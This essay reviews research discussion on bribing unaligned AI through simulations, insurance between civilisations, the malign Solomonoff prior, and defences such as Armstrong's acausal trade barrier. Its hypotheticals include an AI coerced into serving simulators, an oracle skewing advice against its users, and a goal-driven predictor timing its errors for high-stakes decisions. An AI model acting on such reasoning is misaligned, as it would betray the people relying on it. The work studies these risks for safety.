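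Matolcsi is counting on people who don't want their friends and children to die. Since the scheme needs only a tiny share of humanity's resources, a small group could provide that share without anyone else's agreement. The objection also annoyed him. He thinks people who warn parents that AI will kill their children, but wouldn't set aside a billionth of humanity's future resources to make this less likely, should admit that they mainly care about filling the universe with good things.

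Matolcsi worries that he might change his mind. He is afraid now, but if humanity succeeds, he will be safe and may no longer see why he should give up ten good planets, so he wants to commit himself in advance. A commenter objected that nothing would hold him to it, just as nothing holds an adult to a childhood promise to spend all his money on comic books. Matolcsi thought that an adult who had solemnly promised a hundred-millionth of his fortune would usually pay. The commenter replied that people find small sums easy to give up because extra money is worth less to them the more they have, and that this wouldn't be true of future utilitarians.

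Another participant suggested that a young AI would put the chance of payment at 50%. It would then expect five planets instead of ten, which raises the break-even q from 1/11 to 1/6. Such doubts are harder to remove here than in the basic bribe, because nobody today can set up a trustee that is sure to survive the arrival of superintelligence.

Others had warned Matolcsi that acausal trade might carry unknown dangers, such as blackmail. After the discussion, he promised only that he would support the scheme, and spend a significant share of his own resources on it if necessary, provided nobody had found a serious new objection by then.

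### Insurance between civilisations

Some commenters preferred to think of the scheme as insurance. Civilisations that don't yet know whether they will succeed would all want the successful ones to rescue the rest. Each would have to contribute only after it had succeeded, when it could easily spare the resources.

One participant imagined three planets, each with an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. The inhabitants of each would give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. If every planet that keeps control rewards the AIs on the others for sparing their inhabitants, people die only if all three planets lose control. The risk for each falls from 50% to 12.5%.

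Soares doubted that the more competent civilisations would join. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a throat tumour who asks healthy strangers to share the cost of his treatment. They might help out of charity, but not as a form of insurance. The other participant answered that everyone would have wanted to sign up at the age of ten, before anyone had started smoking. Soares thought a civilisation could join on those terms only by ignoring what it could find out about its own competence.

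A civilisation can't sign such a contract in advance with others it can't contact. Once it has succeeded, it would feel bound to give the reward only if it follows the policy it would have chosen before it knew the outcome, and a causal decision theorist doesn't do this.

Soares also expected failures to be correlated. If alignment is too hard for civilisations like ours, all three planets fail and the insurance is worthless. The other participant thought it very unlikely that more than 99.9% of comparable civilisations would fail, even if the problem is hard. If one in a thousand succeeded, each successful civilisation would have 999 others to rescue. Using Matolcsi's estimate for a year's delay, this would take about one part in 100,000 of its resources.

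Matolcsi later said that he would emphasise insurance more if he rewrote the post, although in practice it would involve much the same simulations. The other participant agreed with Soares that kindness was more likely than insurance to save people, but guessed that insurance had about a 35% chance of making a difference, or 20% on Soares's more pessimistic view of AI. Soares conceded that some aliens might pay because of such an agreement, but he expected more of them to buy copies of human minds for their own reasons, which might have nothing to do with what those humans would have wanted.

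## Unwanted offers: simulators who target a reasoner, and designs that ignore them

Matolcsi hopes that a hostile AI will take simulators seriously. People whose AI does what they intended will hope it doesn't, because strangers in another world could use the same method to turn it against them. Yudkowsky warns in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* that a distant superintelligence could run so many copies of an AI that the AI couldn't tell whether it was one of them. If the AI's makers had told it to serve whoever causes its keyboard input, it might then try to serve the superintelligence.

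But these simulators can't send the AI a message, so it needs some other reason to believe in them. In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that one idealised way of forming beliefs is enough to provide that reason.

### Weighing worlds by simplicity

The method is called Solomonoff induction, after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in the 1960s. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu 2020) explains that a program L bits long gets a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. The prior probability of a string of data is the total weight of the programs that print it, regardless of how long they take to run.

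Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only two programs matter. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 13-bit program prints 0101 and then only 1s. (The lengths are made up.) The repeating program is three bits shorter, so it gets eight times the weight, and the probability that the next bit is 0 is 8/9.

Suppose the data are what a certain person types. A program could predict them by simulating the whole universe from the beginning and reading off the typing. This would take an enormous amount of computation, but the program might be shorter than one that simulates only the Earth, because the universe had simpler starting conditions. It would still need many bits to specify where in the universe the person is.

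Another program could simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and display the person's typing somewhere easy to find. If this program is shorter, it gets more weight. Xu compares this situation to writing in a programming language where you have to type almost every character ten times. The shortest way to write a long program in that language is to type one command that runs ordinary code, and the result has all the security flaws of ordinary code.

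The inhabitants of the other universe could predict accurately until somebody relies on the prior for an important decision, and then display whatever would lead to the decision they want. Their deception doesn't make the program longer, because the program contains only the laws and starting conditions of their world. The inhabitants evolve and devise the plan themselves.

Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a world with intelligent life. Its inhabitants can ignore most other worlds. Xu roughly estimates that at most one world in a million uses a version of the prior that favours them, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on the important decisions in those worlds, they gain a factor of a billion, which makes up for about 30 bits of extra program length.

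### Could the simulators get this influence?

Christiano retold his argument as a story in the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. A civilisation discovers that its physics amounts to a very short program, and suspects that it exists inside somebody's induction. It doesn't know which features of its world the program reads, so it writes its message in many places, such as star-sized clumps of matter. Even if there is only a 1% chance that it goes ahead, its message loses just 7 bits of weight.

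The post's author objected that inhabitants who know nothing about where the output comes from can only guess, however intelligent they are. Christiano agreed, but pointed out that the honest program has to locate something too. It must pick out one ordinary camera on Earth, which should take more bits than picking out a signal that somebody designed to be easy to find. This is a good reply, but it compares the lengths of programs that nobody has written.

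In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) describes once thinking that there was no attack, because if the right way of forming beliefs gives weight to simulators, then so should we. Wyeth changed position after noticing that Solomonoff induction leaves out something we know: whatever makes the predictions is itself part of the world. Under the prior, the data could come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so a program for the real world needs extra bits to specify that they come from a decision-maker's sensors. Simulators would only bother to simulate decision-makers, so a program that goes through them can leave out most of those bits. The simulation hypothesis therefore gains weight by accounting for something we already knew.

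Wyeth isn't sure that this saves more bits than it takes to describe the simulators' world. That world would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants would have to care about influencing other worlds, and the target would have to work out what they want. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. No machine in our universe could run Solomonoff induction exactly.

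Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Xu's post, thinks the problem would affect any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and applies them directly to its own observations. In her story, wizards summon a being to save their world. The being wonders why it is the one they summoned, and not a milkmaid or a clump of seawater. It concludes that simulators would have chosen to simulate the summoned being, and tries to please them. One reader suggested that an AI could stop and consult its human supervisor whenever its motives conflicted. Kosoy answered that an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never act. If it tolerated small conflicts, the simulators would get their way, because an AI that reasons like this would find the simulation hypothesis astronomically more likely than the true one, which leaves much more unexplained. The reader still couldn't imagine being more than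 95% confident in any argument of this kind.

### Can many simulations replace a trade?

Wyeth wrote in the comments that the danger is limited for a causal decision theorist, which will only "pay rent" to the universe it believes it is in. A commenter called it an enormous misconception that such agents don't make acausal trades. The commenter argued that simulators could offer an updateless agent an ordinary acausal trade, in which it gives up much of its own universe for a small share of theirs, and could get the same result from a causal decision theorist by running enough simulations of it. In the commenter's example, aliens provably promise to run trillions of simulations and reward the ones that obey, and the target works out that 99.9% of its copies are simulated.

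The claim is partly right. Suppose the target's prior gives the simulators' world a weight of W, compared with 1 for the real world, and that obeying costs the target 1 unit if it is real. An updateless agent that counts both worlds by their prior weight accepts a total reward R when

W · R > 1

A causal thirder obeys on the same condition, however many simulations share the reward, just as its price for the basic bribe matched that of an agent that fixes its policy in advance. (The condition follows from the set-up and does not appear in the discussion.)

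However, the simulations can't replace the reward. If W is 1/1000, the total reward has to exceed 1,000 units. With a million simulations, the odds of being simulated are 1,000 to 1, so the thirder's q is 0.999, as in the commenter's example, and each reward only has to exceed 0.001 units. But a million such rewards add up to 1,000 units. A target with world-directed goals wants them in base reality, so the simulator has to provide that total there even if the simulations use very little computing power.

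Under Solomonoff's prior, the simulators may not even get the high q. Wyeth replied that running a trillion simulations doesn't multiply a civilisation's weight by a trillion. A program that reads its data from one simulation has to specify which one, and picking one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits. This divides each simulation's weight by about a trillion, which cancels the advantage of having so many. Extra simulations do help if they make it easier to find one, but their combined weight can't exceed that of the simulators' world. So q has a ceiling, as it does for a halfer. If the simulations' combined weight is W, each reward must exceed 1/W, so running more of them only increases the total reward.

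The offer is a bad deal for the target when the prior gives the simulators' world too much weight. If W is 1,000 when it should be 1, a total reward of just over 0.001 is enough to make the target give up one unit. The commenter acknowledged that this depends on an error in the prior, but argued that any prior is likely to give *some* world with intelligent life at least ten times the weight it should have.

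Wyeth expected experience to correct such errors, while the commenter replied that no observation can distinguish a perfect simulation from reality. Both have a point, because the target gets evidence only when the simulation departs from what would really happen. If a promised reward doesn't appear, the target can conclude that it is probably real, but by then it may have irreversibly handed over power. A threat can stay credible for longer, since a target that always gives in never finds out what happens when it refuses.

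The target should also learn something each time an important moment passes without interference. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, pointed out that simulators could get around this by ending each simulation after they interfere and starting a new one from a later moment. Wyeth replied that they would eventually run out of moments that are easy to specify. There are fewer than 2^k descriptions shorter than k bits, so most moments in a long history need long descriptions, and programs that interfere at those moments get little weight. But the simulators would run out of easily specified moments slowly, so the target might worry about them for many years.

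### When cheap simulations are enough

Simulators don't need to offer any reward if the target only makes predictions. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines that humans ask an honest oracle whether to fight some aliens or give in to their demands. The oracle has to predict whether the humans' president will approve of the decision ten years later. It believes it is probably in a simulation run by beings who share the aliens' values and will show it an approving president only if it recommends giving in.

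Suppose, with invented figures, that the oracle is 99.9% sure of this, and that a real president would approve of war with probability 0.9 and of giving in with probability 0.1. The oracle then puts the chance of approval at 0.0009 for war and 0.9991 for giving in. The humans lose their territory because of simulations that might contain only the oracle and what it sees.

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for a probability. The decision matters much more in base reality, where whole planets are at stake, than in a short simulation that the simulators then switch off. An agent that weighs these stakes acts almost as if it were certain that it was in base reality. Matolcsi says he bets this way himself, although he thinks he is probably in a simulation.

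This protects an agent from simulators who offer it nothing of value, but not from those who reward it in base reality, as Matolcsi proposed two months earlier with his ten planets. He concedes that simulated beings might receive large rewards in the outer universe, but expects decisions in the outer universe to matter much more. That may be true on the whole, but an agent with reason to expect a particular reward still has to compare it with what it would lose.

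### Armstrong's barrier

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a more direct defence in *Acausal trade barriers*. An agent would get credit only for value that depends on somebody having switched it on.

In his example, Clippy wants paperclips and Stapley wants staples. Neither can affect the other. Each can make either one of the items it wants or ten of the items the other wants. They reason identically and know it, so each assumes the other will choose as it does. Each therefore makes what the other wants, and each gets ten items instead of one. A causal decision theorist would refuse this trade anyway, so the barrier is meant for agents that follow other theories.

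Now suppose that a chance event X, which is almost certain to happen, switches Clippy on. Armstrong changes Clippy's goal from p, the number of paperclips, to

p − E(p | not X)

The subtracted term is the expected number of paperclips if X had failed and Clippy had never run. Stapley can't observe X, so it makes the same items either way.

| | Paperclips if Clippy runs | Paperclips if Clippy never runs | Value to Clippy |
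|---|---|---|---|
| **Each makes what the other wants** | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Each makes what it wants itself** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Clippy no longer gains by trading, and neither does Stapley if its goal is changed in the same way. One reader objected that Armstrong had simply chosen payoffs that make the agents defect, but the answer was that the formula subtracts whatever the trade would have brought, so the designer doesn't need to know the amount. Other readers pointed out that the barrier fails if the distant partner can check whether Clippy exists, and that Clippy might replace other paperclip makers with its own subagents so that their output counts as its own.

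Simulators decide whether X happens inside the simulation and can see what Clippy does next. Suppose they make ten paperclips in base reality whenever a simulated Clippy makes staples. If X doesn't happen in the simulation, there is no Clippy to cooperate, so they make none. The subtracted term is therefore 0, and the reward counts in full. Clippy gains 10 by cooperating if it is simulated and loses 1 if it is real, so it cooperates when q is above 1/11, just as it would without the barrier.

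The barrier makes an agent value roughly what it causes by running. That brings it closer to a causal decision theorist, the kind of agent the simulation bribe is designed for.

### Making simulated worlds count for less

Armstrong recognised this problem and suggested a repair, but warned that any agent that refuses to act as if it were simulated will do worse if it is in fact simulated.

He suggests defining the agent's goal so that it values human flourishing only in a universe that roughly follows the known laws of physics and will last for trillions of years. A simulation detailed enough to qualify would contain people who matter as much as we do, so the agent would do no harm by caring about them.

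An agent with this goal would ignore every apparent miracle. If a booming voice came from all the electrons in the universe, the agent would attribute it to a quantum fluke. To keep the agent competent in such worlds, Armstrong would multiply the value of each world by a measure of its realism, which would be close to 1 for plausible worlds and much lower for miraculous or obviously simulated ones.

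Simulators can compensate for this discount by increasing the reward or q. Suppose simulated worlds count for a thousandth as much as real ones and Clippy's q is 0.9. The reward then has to exceed 111 paperclips, compared with about 0.11 without the discount. Armstrong recommends capping the value of any outcome. With a cap of 100 paperclips, no reward is large enough. But if the simulators can raise q to 0.99, a reward of just over 10 is enough. He therefore also wants to make sure that realistic worlds have a much higher total probability than simulated ones, and that ordinary events don't change the ratio. If the agent can't alter the measure of realism, applying it is equivalent to changing the agent's prior in this way.

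The repair is also weaker when the reward arrives outside the simulation, because the simulators' own universe may follow the known laws of physics. Matolcsi's ten planets would then pass Armstrong's test, and the designers would instead have to discount what happens to those planets because of how the agent came to influence them. The repair also depends on what its designers know about physics. If they are wrong about an important law, the agent may treat the real world as a miracle.

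### Leaving simulators out of the agent's beliefs

A designer could instead stop the agent from considering simulators at all. *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, makes a similar recommendation. It says that the first advanced AI should not think about aliens at all, because no known task requires an AI with limited responsibilities to think about distant superintelligences. The entry admits that this would exclude a question that a capable AI would naturally consider, for example when trying to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations.

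An agent that assigns zero probability to being in a simulation may lose little accuracy at first, because a faithful simulation produces the same observations as the real world. Once the simulators interfere, the agent can't learn what is happening, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. It has to explain each intervention by coincidence or by a false law of nature. An agent whose makers test it in simulations would also be wrong about those tests, unless the makers made an exception for them.

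The designer may have trouble even finding the beliefs they want to exclude. One participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post pointed out that the agent doesn't have to think in terms of simulations. Its model of the world might start predicting that most of its options lead to disaster. That prediction would contain no reference to a simulator, and the designer might not be able to see where it came from.

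Another participant hoped that a better decision theory would solve the problem. Simulators will only target an agent that responds to them, so an agent that never responds should expect no simulators, much as an agent that commits to ignoring threats should expect no threats. The reply was that any decision theory needs beliefs about the situation before it can recommend an action, and the simulators may already have influenced those beliefs.

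The designer could also exclude programs that take too long to run. Simulating a civilisation that in turn simulates the target takes a huge amount of computation, so a time limit should rule out most such programs. But it would also rule out an exact simulation of our universe, so the agent would have to rely on faster approximations, as scientists mostly do. Critics worry that the fastest good predictor might itself be a reasoner with its own goals.

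Defenders of the time limit cite a mathematical guarantee that if some program within the limits predicts well, the agent's total prediction error can exceed that program's by no more than roughly the program's length in bits. But the guarantee doesn't restrict when the errors occur. Giving a probability of 1/1000 to something that then happens adds about 10 bits of error. With a guarantee of 1,000 bits, the agent could make a hundred mistakes of that size, and a predictor with its own goals could save them for the decisions that matter most.
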